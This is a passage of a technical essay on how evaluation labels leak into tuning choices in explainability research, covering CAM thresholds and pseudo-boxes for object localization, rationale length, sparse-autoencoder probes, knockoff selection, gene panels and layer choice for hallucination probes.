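In his doctoral thesis, *Deep Weakly Supervised Learning Networks for Object Localization*, Murtaza (2025) attributes heatmaps that cover only an object's most distinctive parts to the training objective. That would also explain the decline, since a network may respond to the whole bird at first and later learn that the beak is enough to tell two species apart. The same mismatch affects methods that find an action in a video using only a label for the whole video. According to *Learning High-Quality Pseudo-Labels for Point-Supervised Temporal Action Localization* (2026), the classifiers in these methods give high scores to the most distinctive moments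 and low scores to the rest, which makes the complete action difficult to recover.

Some rules for stopping training use signals such as the network's gradients or changes in its predictions instead of a validation set. Murtaza and colleagues note that these rules assume that training and testing involve the same task. Applied to CAM, they would select the best classifier, which is not the goal.

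The table shows how much this lowers performance on the test birds. Murtaza and colleagues chose the network using boxes in the first column and class accuracy in the second. Every network still uses the threshold that works best on the test boxes, so the difference comes only from the choice of network.

| Method | Network chosen with boxes | Network chosen by class accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
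| CAM | 70.4 | 67.0 | 3.4 |
| HaS | 75.9 | 67.6 | 8.2 |
| ACoL | 74.6 | 66.6 | 8.0 |
| ADL | 76.6 | 67.8 | 8.8 |
| SAT | 92.1 | 79.7 | 12.4 |
| F-CAM | 89.8 | 25.0 | 64.9 |

F-CAM, a 2022 method that learns to enlarge CAM's coarse map to full resolution, loses by far the most. Class accuracy is probably a poor measure of how well the enlarging part of the network has trained. On ImageNet, the eight methods tested lost between about 1 and 10 points.

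HaS, ACoL and ADL beat CAM by 4 to 6 points when settings are chosen using boxes, but all four methods are within 1.2 points of each other when settings are chosen by class accuracy. So in this experiment, nearly all of the three successors' advantage over CAM depended on the box labels, and a user with only species names would have had little reason to prefer them.

Murtaza and colleagues also tried more settings for the three successors than for CAM. They tested 180 combinations of the four settings that all methods share, such as the learning rate, and paired each combination with different values of a method's own settings. CAM has no settings of its own in this search, so it was tested with only the 180 shared combinations. Choe and colleagues' re-test avoided this imbalance by giving the methods equal budgets.

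### The automatic threshold costs far more

The loss is much larger when the user must also set the threshold without boxes, as in the comparison where CAM located only 33.0% of the test birds. Murtaza and colleagues report 29.4% when they also chose the training configuration on the validation birds.

Their results table lists both figures in rows for thresholds picked on the test set, but this appears to be a labelling error. The introduction says the comparison is between oracle thresholds and Otsu's method, and the legend of the matching chart in Murtaza's thesis also names Otsu. The 33.0% cannot be the oracle result, because the best test threshold gives 67.0% for the same CAM network selected by class accuracy, as the table above shows.

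The fall from 70.4% therefore has two parts:

70.4 − 33.0 = (70.4 − 67.0) + (67.0 − 33.0)

Choosing the network by class accuracy cost 3.4 points, and replacing the oracle threshold with Otsu's cost 34.0.

Choosing settings on validation photographs instead of test photographs, with true boxes on both, lowered CAM's score by only 1.2 points, all from the choice of threshold. Using no boxes lowered it from 69.2% to 29.4%. The gain from using labels was therefore about 40 points, while the selection bias was at most about one point.

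However, the 40-point loss depends on what the user does instead of tuning on labels. A user who copied the 20% threshold from the original CAM paper might have lost much less, but Murtaza and colleagues did not test that.

### Making boxes by machine

Their own remedy is to have existing software draw boxes, called *pseudo-boxes*, on the validation photographs. They compared three sources of these boxes. *Selective Search*, which needs no training, merges neighbouring regions that look alike and proposes a box around each merged region. A *region proposal network* (RPN) is trained on boxed photographs to propose boxes around anything that looks like an object. The third source is CLIP, which can produce a heatmap for a named class.

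For Selective Search and RPN, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Generate many candidate boxes for each validation photograph and keep the 20% with the highest scores.
2. Train a classifier on the class labels, compute its CAM heatmap, and keep the candidates that contain the heatmap's highest point.
3. If several remain, keep the one that gets the strongest response from the classifier. This is the pseudo-box.
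4. Choose the network and the threshold whose boxes agree best with the pseudo-boxes.
5. Apply both unchanged to the test photographs, and score the results against the true boxes.

With CLIP, one heatmap replaces the first three steps. Murtaza and colleagues prompted CLIP with the class name, used Otsu's method to threshold the heatmap, and drew a box around the largest bright patch.

The second step works because a CAM heatmap locates an object more reliably than it traces the object's outline. The heatmap's highest point fell inside the true box on 98.7% of the validation birds and 88.1% of the ImageNet validation photographs. With RPN, taking the best-scoring candidate gave an average IoU of 69.8% on the birds, and the full procedure raised it only to 71.2%. The gain on ImageNet was larger, from 54.0% to 61.1%.

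The fourth step maximises

M(θ) = (1/N) × Σᵢ ℓ(bᵢ(θ), ôᵢ)

where θ is a candidate network with its threshold, bᵢ(θ) is its box for photograph i, ôᵢ is the pseudo-box, and ℓ measures their agreement, for example by IoU. With true boxes in place of ôᵢ, this is the ordinary validation score. The pseudo-box version can be too high or too low without doing any harm, as long as it peaks at the same settings. In the example that Murtaza and colleagues plot, which is CAM on the birds, it peaked after a similar number of epochs.

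### How wrong can the boxes be?

Before using pseudo-boxes, Murtaza and colleagues deliberately damaged the true validation boxes. They rescaled each box by up to 50% in either direction, shifted it and changed its proportions, at ten levels of severity. The damaged boxes' average IoU with the originals ranged from 90% at the mildest level to 41% at the most severe. At each level, they ran 300 experiments with different CAM configurations and used the damaged boxes to decide when to stop training. Even at the most severe level, localization on the test bird images was about as good as with the true boxes.

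This is good evidence that rough boxes can be used to choose a stopping point, but much weaker evidence for the whole procedure. The damage was random, so a box was about as likely to be too large as too small, and such errors partly cancel over 1,000 photographs. A real annotator may make the same mistake every time. The experiment also scored each network at its best threshold on the test boxes, so it didn't test whether damaged boxes can be used to set a threshold.

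### Results with pseudo-boxes

The main experiment covered CAM, HaS, ACoL, ADL and four methods from 2020 to 2023, three of them built on transformer networks. It took about 27,000 GPU hours, three times as many as the re-test by Choe and colleagues. The scores below are percentages of test photographs with a correct box at an IoU of 0.5.

| Basis for choosing configuration and threshold | CAM, birds | Mean of eight methods, birds | Mean of eight methods, ImageNet |
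|---|---|---|---|
| True boxes, test photographs | 70.40 | 79.6 | 64.4 |
| True boxes, validation photographs | 69.20 | 77.8 | 64.4 |
| RPN pseudo-boxes, validation | 68.93 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| CLIP pseudo-boxes, validation | 67.98 | 77.7 | 63.9 |
| Selective Search pseudo-boxes, validation | 22.79 | 25.2 | 49.2 |
| Class accuracy, with Otsu's threshold | 29.37 | 40.6 | 44.7 |

With pseudo-boxes from RPN or CLIP, CAM came within about a point of its score with true validation boxes. On the birds, RPN's pseudo-boxes led to better results than the true boxes for six of the eight methods. Since pseudo-boxes can hardly locate the birds better than true boxes do, luck probably plays some part in any choice based on 1,000 photographs, and differences of a point or two between these rows probably mean little.

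Pseudo-boxes also restored the order of the methods. With RPN's boxes, HaS, ACoL and ADL were again 5 to 7 points ahead of CAM on the bird images. The results were less even on ImageNet, where using RPN's boxes instead of true validation boxes lowered SAT's score by 4.7 points and ADL's by 2.9. CLIP's boxes never lowered any method's score by more than 1.3 points.

Selective Search performed very poorly on the birds, doing worse than Otsu's method, which uses no validation photographs. Its pseudo-boxes had an average IoU of only 40% with the true boxes, compared with 71% for RPN and 69% for CLIP. But selection still worked at the most severe level of the noise experiment, where the IoU was almost the same.

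For CAM, the procedure failed mainly at setting the threshold. CAM scored 69.9% when Selective Search's boxes were used to choose only the stopping point, 61.2% when they were also used to choose the configuration, and 22.8% when they were used to set the threshold as well.

A threshold is more vulnerable to annotator errors than the order of networks is, because it directly controls the size of the predicted box. In the invented bird example with four thresholds, 0.10 gave a box that was too large and 0.50 gave one that was too small. An annotator that always draws boxes as large as the first would agree best with 0.10, and one that always draws only the head would agree best with 0.50. The prediction misses in both cases. Either error would lower the scores of most networks in a similar way, so their order could stay roughly intact even though the chosen threshold is wrong.

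Even the order is unreliable. When ADL's configuration was chosen using Selective Search, ADL scored 32.1% on the birds with its best test threshold, compared with 75.0% when the configuration was chosen on the test set.

Some methods are much less sensitive to the choice of threshold. Murtaza's thesis adds results for DiPS, a method he and his colleagues designed and had found to work well over a wide range of thresholds. When all settings were chosen with Selective Search, DiPS still located 96.5% of the birds, against 96.4% with true validation boxes. On ImageNet, however, its accuracy fell from 69.3% to 60.4%. A user without labels has good reason to prefer such a method to one that scores slightly higher, but only at a threshold that takes labels to find.

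### Where the supervision went

RPN was trained on hand-drawn boxes. Murtaza and colleagues name Pascal VOC and MS-COCO as typical sources of these boxes, and both photograph collections include boxed birds. The user doesn't have to draw any boxes, so the practical objection to labelled validation sets doesn't apply, but the resulting score still depends on localization labels from other photographs.

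CLIP learned from millions of captions instead of boxes, which is weaker supervision but still far more than the species names the task supposedly allows. Selective Search was the only one of the three that learned from no labels, and the only one that failed. The experiment therefore shows that users can borrow supervision from other datasets, not that they can choose settings from class labels alone.

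Choosing among the annotators also requires ground truth. Murtaza and colleagues needed the true boxes to learn that RPN and CLIP work and Selective Search does not. In his thesis, Murtaza recommends pseudo-boxes from any off-the-shelf region proposal generator, which is too broad given his own results. A user could at least look at twenty pseudo-boxes before relying on them, since boxes that overlap the birds by only 40% on average would be easy to spot. This check uses a little ground truth, so the user should disclose it.

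The procedure also has its own settings, such as keeping the top 20% of candidates. Murtaza and colleagues measured the quality of the pseudo-boxes after each step by comparing them with the true validation boxes. They do not say whether those measurements influenced the design. The entry for the 20% setting in the audit table would be "unknown".

If the annotator is good enough to tune CAM, a user might do better to use the annotator's boxes instead of CAM's. RPN's pseudo-boxes had an average IoU of 71.2% on the validation birds, while CAM's boxes, from a network chosen with those pseudo-boxes, reached 56.9% on the test birds. On ImageNet, CLIP's pseudo-boxes averaged 64.4%, and the best of the eight methods, SAT, reached 62.8%. The pseudo-boxes and the methods' boxes were scored on different photographs, so small gaps are uncertain, but CAM's deficit on the birds is too large to explain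 that way.

Choe and colleagues similarly showed that training on the validation boxes works better than using them for tuning. The newer Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines objects in a photograph but needs prompts and does not name what it outlines. Murtaza expects weakly supervised methods to remain useful for supplying those prompts. A researcher explaining a particular classifier also can't substitute CLIP's box, because it comes from a different network.

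### When the method resembles the annotator

Murtaza and colleagues found that CAM scored higher against CLIP's pseudo-boxes than against the true boxes. They suggest that a model's predictions can match one kind of annotation better than another. CAM's boxes and CLIP's pseudo-boxes both came from heatmaps, so they may well share errors, such as leaving out an animal's tail. A pseudo-box score is therefore a poor estimate of how often the method will find the object, even when the score leads to good settings.

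Using pseudo-boxes to choose between methods makes the problem worse. *TeD-Loc* (2025), another method from Murtaza's group, trains its network on regions sampled from CLIP heatmaps thresholded with Otsu's method. CLIP's pseudo-boxes come from almost the same process, so a comparison based on them would reward TeD-Loc for reproducing CLIP's mistakes and penalise a rival that corrected them. Repeating the comparison with RPN's boxes would reduce this risk.

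Object detection scores can depend heavily on the source of the annotations. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) compares detectors trained on machine-made labels with detectors trained on the original labels of KITTI, a collection of driving scenes. The detectors trained on machine-made labels scored significantly worse against KITTI's original annotations but better against a stricter and more complete set. One detector, YOLOv8-L, fell from 78% to 22% when the annotations changed. A detector can learn its annotators' habits, which raise its score only if the same annotators labeled the test set.

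### Outside everyday photographs

Tissue images are harder because few existing annotators can identify the relevant regions in them. Murtaza and colleagues tested two collections, GLaS (colon tissue) and CAMELYON (lymph nodes), using outlines made from another classifier's CAM heatmaps. On GLaS, the network chosen with these outlines had a pixel average precision of 66.4, compared with 69.8 for the network chosen with true outlines. On CAMELYON, the scores were 29.7 and 30.6, respectively.

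The CAMELYON test could hardly have exposed a bad annotator, because almost any outlines seem to have led to the same network. The team also tried ten sets of true outlines eroded to different degrees, and eight of them gave exactly the same score as the machine-made outlines, 29.74. Pixel average precision also uses no threshold, so the test left out the choice of threshold, which is what went most wrong on the birds. Murtaza is more cautious in his thesis, where he writes that the protocol's adaptability to medical imaging "remains limited" because it needs a model trained or fine-tuned on the same kind of image.

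### Declaring borrowed labels

The protocol seems to have drawn little direct response so far, but other researchers who work with machine-made labels must also decide what to call label-free. *Can Frozen Hyperspherical Features Guide the Selection of Pseudo Masks?* (2026) answers this clearly for its method, which picks one of several machine-made outlines for each image. The selector uses no ground truth, but the researchers used 1,085 annotated images to choose the training configuration for the networks that learn from the selected outlines. They disclose this and call only the selector label-free.

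Someone who tunes CAM with RPN's pseudo-boxes could likewise report that they chose the settings without using any boxes from the bird photographs, that RPN was trained on boxes from other collections, and how many of its pseudo-boxes they checked by eye. A reader with a different kind of image could then judge whether a suitable annotator exists for it.

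## Choosing how many features an explanation keeps

A heatmap threshold determines how many pixels count as the object. Many other explanations come from cutting off a ranked list, such as the ten words that mattered most to a text classifier or the sixteen SAE latents that best indicate a topic. The researcher chooses which features to keep and how many, and ground truth can influence both choices.

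### What knowing the true count is worth

*Rationale extraction* trains a model to pick out the words that justify a text's class label, such as the part of a beer review that explains a good rating for aroma. Researchers compare these words with the ones a person marked. As with heatmap pixels, precision is the share of the kept words that are marked, and recall is the share of the marked words that are kept. F1 is their harmonic mean:

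F1 = 2 × marked words kept / (words kept + marked words)

Suppose a person marked 12 words in a 100-word review, and a method has ranked all 100 by importance.

| Words kept | Marked words among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 11 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.52 |

The ranking is the same in every row. A researcher who knows that the person marked 12 words can keep 12 and score about 0.2 higher than someone who guessed 6 or 30. Precision and recall are equal in the middle row because both fractions have the same denominator. An auditor who sees nearly equal values in a published table should therefore ask how the number of words to keep was chosen.

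*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) reports results on artificial graphs for two methods that kept about 20% of each graph's nodes. One had 36.5% precision and 36.5% recall, and the other had 40.1% precision and 40.4% recall. Because precision and recall were nearly equal, the number of nodes kept must have been close to the number annotated, but these figures can't show whether anyone used the annotations to choose that number.

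For beer and hotel reviews, the paper states that the researchers adjusted the methods to keep about 15% of the words because people had marked roughly 10 to 20%. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) explains that only the test reviews in these collections have marked words. The 15% therefore came from the evaluation labels.

This leak is mild because a single share of words kept for every dataset fits none of them exactly. The share that people marked equals the share kept times precision, divided by recall. It is about 19% for the appearance of beers and 9% for the cleanliness of hotels. Keeping 15% of the words would limit even a perfect ranking for cleanliness to an F1 of about 0.75. The comparison between methods is reasonably fair because they all kept a similar share, but a user with unmarked reviews would not know whether to keep 5% or 40%.

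Copying a rationale length from another dataset is risky, since lengths differ considerably across the collections in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for rationale extraction. Methods can also choose the length themselves, but in *SPECTRA* (2021), those without a length budget produced rationales that varied in size and matched human ones less well. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) computes a separate length for each text, but caps it at a preset length.

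Tuning other settings can leak more label information. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) used only about 200 marked hotel reviews for each aspect, too few to set some aside for validation. The researchers tried five values of each setting and reported the best test score among runs where the share of words kept was within two percentage points of a preset target. They ran the same kind of search for every method, which keeps the comparison fair, but the scores still include both selection bias and a gain that depends on the labels.

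Researchers who explain predictions about graphs, such as molecules, can avoid choosing how many edges to keep by computing AUC over all of them. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) warns that this gives overly optimistic results, because most edges are irrelevant and easy to rank low. For example, if ten of a graph's 1,000 edges matter and a method ranks 40 irrelevant edges first and then those ten, its AUC is 950/990, or 0.96. A user who keeps the method's top ten edges would still get none of the ten that matter.

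### Probing with a few latents

SAE probing works on the same principle, with latents in place of words. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used this recipe:

1. Run the language model on labelled training texts and record one layer's activations at the last token of each.
2. Pass the activations through an SAE, which gives thousands of latent values per text.
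3. For each latent, average its value over the texts that have the property and over those that don't, and take the absolute difference between the two averages.
4. Keep the k latents with the largest differences.
5. Fit a logistic regression to those k values, choosing the strength of its penalty on validation data.
6. Compute the AUC on test texts.

The third step favours latents with large values. A latent that averages 5.0 with the property and 4.0 without it ranks above one that averages 0.6 with it and 0 without it, even if the second responds only to the property.

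The ranking uses only training labels, but evaluation labels can still influence other choices. Public collections offer SAEs of many widths for the same layer, and several levels of sparsity (the average number of latents active at once) for each width. A researcher who tries them all and reports the SAE with the best test AUC has used the evaluation labels to select it, and the same can happen when choosing k.

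Researchers can also use labels to pick the single best latent. Kantamneni and colleagues scored each of the top 128 latents on its own and had a language model describe the best one for each dataset. This is a sensible way to find latents worth examining, but the best latent's score would be partly luck if it were computed on the same test examples used to choose it. If all 128 latents were useless and their errors independent, the best would average an AUC of about 0.65 on a balanced test set of 100 texts, the smallest size in the study, and about 0.53 on one of 1,945 texts, the average size.

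A high score may also hold for only one kind of text. One latent had an AUC of 0.99 for detecting the phrase "living room" in English, but 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French.

### Does an SAE add anything to the toolkit?

They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They compared SAE probes with five baselines that read the model's raw activations:

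- logistic regression
- logistic regression after compressing the activations to their main directions of variation
- nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

Each method got ten candidate settings, and validation AUC decided between them.

Their "quiver of arrows" test treats each method as an arrow available to a practitioner. For each task, it picks the baseline with the highest validation AUC and records that method's test AUC. It then adds the SAE probes and repeats the choice:

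gain = test AUC of the method picked with SAE probes available − test AUC of the method picked without them

Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.92 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, while an SAE probe has 0.93 and 0.89. A researcher who picks the method with the higher validation AUC would choose the SAE probe and record a loss of 0.01 on the test data. If they picked by test AUC instead, they would keep logistic regression and record a gain of zero. Adding a method can never lower the best test AUC but can raise it by chance, so even a useless method would sometimes appear to help.

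With plenty of balanced data, Kantamneni and colleagues chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks based on validation AUC, and average test AUC fell slightly. They had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, but SAE probes still brought no meaningful average improvement.

They also flipped up to half the training labels and, on eight tasks, tested the probes on a different kind of text from the training text. Because the validation data no longer resembled the test data, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average with flipped labels and often generalised worse to the new kind of text.

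In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines on one dataset. They used each latent's largest value anywhere in the text, whereas the recipe above uses only its value at the last token. To test whether this explained the difference in results, Kantamneni and colleagues compared win rates, the share of datasets on which an SAE probe came out ahead.

| What the SAE probe reads | What the baseline reads | SAE win rate |
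|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Largest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen on validation data | Last token or a learned weighting of all tokens, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

These percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so a handful of datasets accounts for the changes. The paper, however, describes a sample of 60 datasets.

The rise to 19.6% came from giving the SAE probes the whole text while the baseline still got only one token. The fall to 8.7% came after two changes at once, a stronger baseline and a choice between versions on validation data, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. But selection seems to matter less than the weak baseline, which explains most of the apparent advantage in this study. When Kantamneni and colleagues left out the quiver procedure and compared the best SAE probe directly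 with the best baseline on test AUC, the SAE probe still did worse on average.

Their own procedure used some evaluation labels. Before the main experiments, they trained probes on every available SAE for the layer, with many values of k, and compared average test AUC over all the datasets. They then kept the least sparse SAE at each of three widths, with k set to 16 or 128. They acknowledge that this is a slight leak. It favours the SAE probes, which makes their failure to help more convincing. The choice of layer favoured the baselines instead, because the experiments used the layer where the baselines did best.

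### A different k, a different winner

In those preliminary comparisons, a larger k nearly always gave a better probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for SAE quality, and found that this doesn't make a larger k better for comparing SAEs. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so that he could measure how closely each latent's direction matched a known feature. He then checked whether the benchmark ranked the SAEs in the same order as this measure did. The table gives the rank correlations.

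| Test, with the number of latents used | Smallest number | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for one known feature (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probe for a combination of known features (1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Detecting a single feature is too easy when the probe can use 16 latents (k = 16). Almost every SAE scored above 99%, so accuracy barely distinguished them, although their true match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A concept that combines several features can require more than one latent. For example, recognising the letter L may take one latent for the capital and another for the lower case, and a probe with k = 1 cannot use both. The best k therefore depends on how the SAE divides up the concept, which a researcher doesn't know in advance.

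The test in the last row trains a classifier on biased examples, such as texts in which every doctor is a man. It then switches off the latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. With 100 or more latents switched off, better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with ten switched off, an SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends dropping this test.

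On a real model, Gemma-2-2b, he compared four variants of one SAE design, which is closer to what developers do when they try to improve an SAE. In the original version of sparse probing, which uses five datasets, the rankings at k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4. He also ran a version based on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected, training each variant three times from different random starting points. At k = 16, a different variant ranked first in each of the three rounds of training.

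Developers can avoid picking a flattering k by fixing it beforehand or reporting results for every value. Scoring on more datasets also helps. When Chanin repeatedly scored the same SAE at k = 1, two single scores had to differ by 0.035 to be reliably different with five datasets, but by only 0.004 with 113.

### Would random features do as well?

A probe trained on k selected features may score well even if those features are no better than a random set of k. To check, researchers can draw many random sets of k features, train and score a probe on each in the same way, and see where the selected set's score falls among the random sets' scores.

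In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) did this for neurons, the individual units of a layer, in four language models that answered medical questions. They ranked the neurons by how well each one alone separated wrong answers from correct ones, and trained probes on the top k. The scores below are AUCs.

| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer |
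|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 |

Selection helped mainly below about 50 neurons, and by about 300 the selected and random sets did equally well. The probes do detect wrong answers, but these results don't show that the top 500 neurons are responsible for them. Changing the selected neurons also affected the models' answers little more than changing random ones did, with a difference of 0.004 and a confidence interval that included zero.

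The number of neurons that carry the signal is just as uncertain, because probes that score about equally well can keep very different numbers of them. AUC peaked at roughly 300 to 750 neurons. A different probe, in which training sets the number by pushing most weights to zero, kept between 1,619 and 3,806 and scored within 0.01 of the best result for each model.

The researchers scored the probes by cross-validation but do not say whether they ranked the neurons separately within each split. If they ranked the neurons on all the examples, the selected sets had an advantage over the random ones, which would make the near-tie even more striking. With about 21,000 examples per model, any such advantage would be small.

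The control tests only the choice of features. If a researcher used the test labels to choose the layer or k, the selected and random sets both benefit, and comparing them won't reveal the inflation.

### Using false copies to set the count

Researchers can also let a statistical rule decide how many features to keep. With 32,768 latents, hundreds may appear related to a property by chance. *Knockoffs* are a way to control the *false discovery rate*, which is the average share of irrelevant features among those a procedure selects. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that relates to the other features as the original does. It is generated without using the labels, so it cannot carry any information about them beyond what the original features carry.

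Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, using a small language model called Pythia-70M:

1. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activity, which needs no labels.
2. He generated a knockoff for each, making 1,024 features.
3. He fitted one logistic regression to all of them, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.
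4. For each latent he computed W, the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
5. He chose the smallest threshold t that satisfied

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

6. He kept every latent with W of at least t.

The rule works because an irrelevant latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents that lose by at least t therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones win by at least t. In this experiment, t was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. At most 11 latents can have lost by that margin, since the ratio had to stay below 0.1.

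With a target of 0.1, the procedure selects either no latents or at least ten, because the numerator is 1 even if no latent loses by the required margin. It therefore can't be used to show that a single latent represents positive sentiment.

The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real latents. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents followed a multivariate normal distribution, but SAE latents are often exactly zero, and one of those he selected was active on only about 5% of the sentences. The experiment therefore hasn't confirmed the 10% target. Even with perfect knockoffs, 10% would be an average over repeated experiments, so he goes too far in suggesting that researchers can report at most 10% false positives among these 129.

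He also concludes that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal. That doesn't follow, because a useful latent can go unselected when several others carry the same information and the classifier splits the weight among them. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on its training sentences, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would do on new ones. A researcher who adopts the method should fit a probe to the selected latents and score it on separate test data.

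The procedure needs labels for the property, as any probe does, but they can all be training labels. The researcher chooses an acceptable error rate beforehand instead of trying values of k until one looks good.

### Equally accurate models, different genes

Keeping evaluation labels out of every choice doesn't guarantee a single answer, because other settings can determine which features rank highest. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) showed this with classifiers that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. She split the patients into training and test sets in 100 ways and fitted logistic regressions with 100 penalty strengths on each split. Accuracy averaged 98.4% and differed by only 0.21 percentage points between models with strong and weak penalties.

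The strongly and weakly penalised models relied on different genes, however. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes for the strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 divisions, but never for the weakly penalised models. Other studies have found reduced levels of HMGCS2 in bowel tumours.

Researchers in genomics often fit models over a grid of settings, average the explanations and publish the top genes. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who did this with ten penalty strengths on each of ten divisions of the data. The gene HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 reports, because a conventional grid contained too few strongly penalised models for it to rank among the top genes after averaging.

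She then gave the simulated researchers the same patients but two different grids, one centred on strong penalties and the other on weak ones. Average accuracy differed by 0.06 points. If each researcher took the top ten genes forward for laboratory work, the two lists would share 6.8 genes on average. Without 25 genes that all the models agreed on, which a researcher would probably treat as known, the lists would share only 2.4.

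Test accuracy doesn't reveal this, because it measures how well the models recognise tumours, and models from both grids do that equally well. A researcher who expects to find HMGCS2 could therefore adjust the grid until that gene appears, and the tuning would be hard to detect because the reported accuracy would hardly change. If the researcher then scored the gene list against known cancer genes, they would have chosen the grid using evaluation labels.

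Some researchers keep only the genes that recur across many models, so they choose a required frequency instead of a number of genes. When Bensmail required a gene to be in the top 50 of at least 30% of a researcher's models, the average list had 56 genes and included 46% of those found only under the strongest penalties. At 70%, it had 24 genes and included none of those. The stricter list leaves out findings that are reproducible under a particular range of penalties, although it looks more reliable and all its genes appeared together in at least one fitted model.

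She also reconstructed a published biomarker study and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the patients. The closest refit contained 23 of the 50 genes that the standard workflow would report, and none of the 50 appeared in all 20 refits. A table of how often each gene appears at each penalty strength would show readers which findings depend on the grid, and the researcher has already fitted the models it requires.

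## Choosing layers and steering strengths in language models

A language model usually has dozens of layers, and researchers can train a probe on any of them. Trying them all is quick. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) scored a probe at every layer in about 30 seconds, using 5,000 examples. Researchers therefore often train one probe per layer and report the best. Steering vectors also need a strength. The right strength depends on the layer, so researchers usually search over both together.

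### A best layer picked on 80 test items

Researchers have recently built several probes to detect *hallucinations*, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested such probes on three chat models and four datasets. Each dataset had 400 items, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Aiersilan trained probes at every layer from three random starting points and reported the "best block" (layer). For linear probes, the best AUCs ranged from 0.904 to 1.000.

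Aiersilan defines the best block as the one with the highest AUC averaged over the three runs, and computes the probes' AUC on the test items. Read literally, this means the layer was chosen using the test labels. As described, the method does not use the 40 validation items for that choice. An auditor would record the use of test labels as "yes, according to the text" and check the released code for confirmation.

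With 80 test items, half of them true, an AUC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.034. If all 33 candidates (32 layers and the input embedding) were equally good and their scores had a correlation of 0.9, picking the best would inflate the AUC by about 0.02. The actual inflation is probably smaller, because the early layers are clearly worse, which leaves fewer candidates that could score highest.

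Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would do at most 0.02 worse than using the best layer for each dataset. That difference includes both luck and real improvement. But the suggested layers, such as layer 15 for Llama, also came from these results, so the difference might be larger for a layer fixed beforehand.

An error of 0.02 is too small to change the main finding. Other detectors, which sample several answers and measure how much they vary, never scored above 0.541, and the best probe scored at least 0.367 higher in every comparison. Aiersilan attributes much of this gap to the test design, in which only the probes read the answer being judged.

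Small neural networks and linear probes never differed by more than 0.010, which is too little to rank them. The choice of best layer can also be arbitrary. On a dataset of simple facts, several late layers reached an AUC of 1.000, and the "best" layer for Llama was the last one with a linear probe but layer 28 with a neural network.

### What the best layer is worth

Lee and colleagues measured how much performance drops when a layer is chosen without the evaluation labels. They trained logistic regressions to separate factual from hallucinated answers, using three models and three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples. The figures are averages over the nine model-dataset combinations.

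| Layers used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.944 |
| Oracle layer | 0.952 |
| Five layers chosen by cross-validation, averaged | 0.954 |

The oracle layer beats the middle layer by only 0.011, so using the middle layer loses little. The loss from using the last layer is three times as large.

LayerMix, the method in the bottom row, cross-validates a probe at each layer using only the training data. It keeps the five layers with the highest AUCs, trains a new probe at each on all the training data, and averages the new probes' predicted probabilities. In a wider test of 25 models on the same datasets, LayerMix matched or beat the oracle layer in 72 of 75 combinations of model and dataset.

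Lee and colleagues also repeated the procedure with a stricter nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer without using the examples it is scored on. The estimates changed by at most 0.010, so any optimistic bias was small.

One reason is the number of examples. For the smallest dataset, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.004 if the classes are balanced. Picking the best of 32 layers would add only about 0.0025 to the AUC, under the same assumptions that gave 0.02 for Aiersilan's 80 test items. For the largest dataset, it would add less than 0.001.

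Another reason is that neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, since each layer adds its output to the activations it receives. On one dataset, the five layers chosen for the Qwen model were 17 to 21, and each had a cross-validated AUC above 0.93. Picking a worse layer from these five, or the one that scored best by luck, would change the result little.

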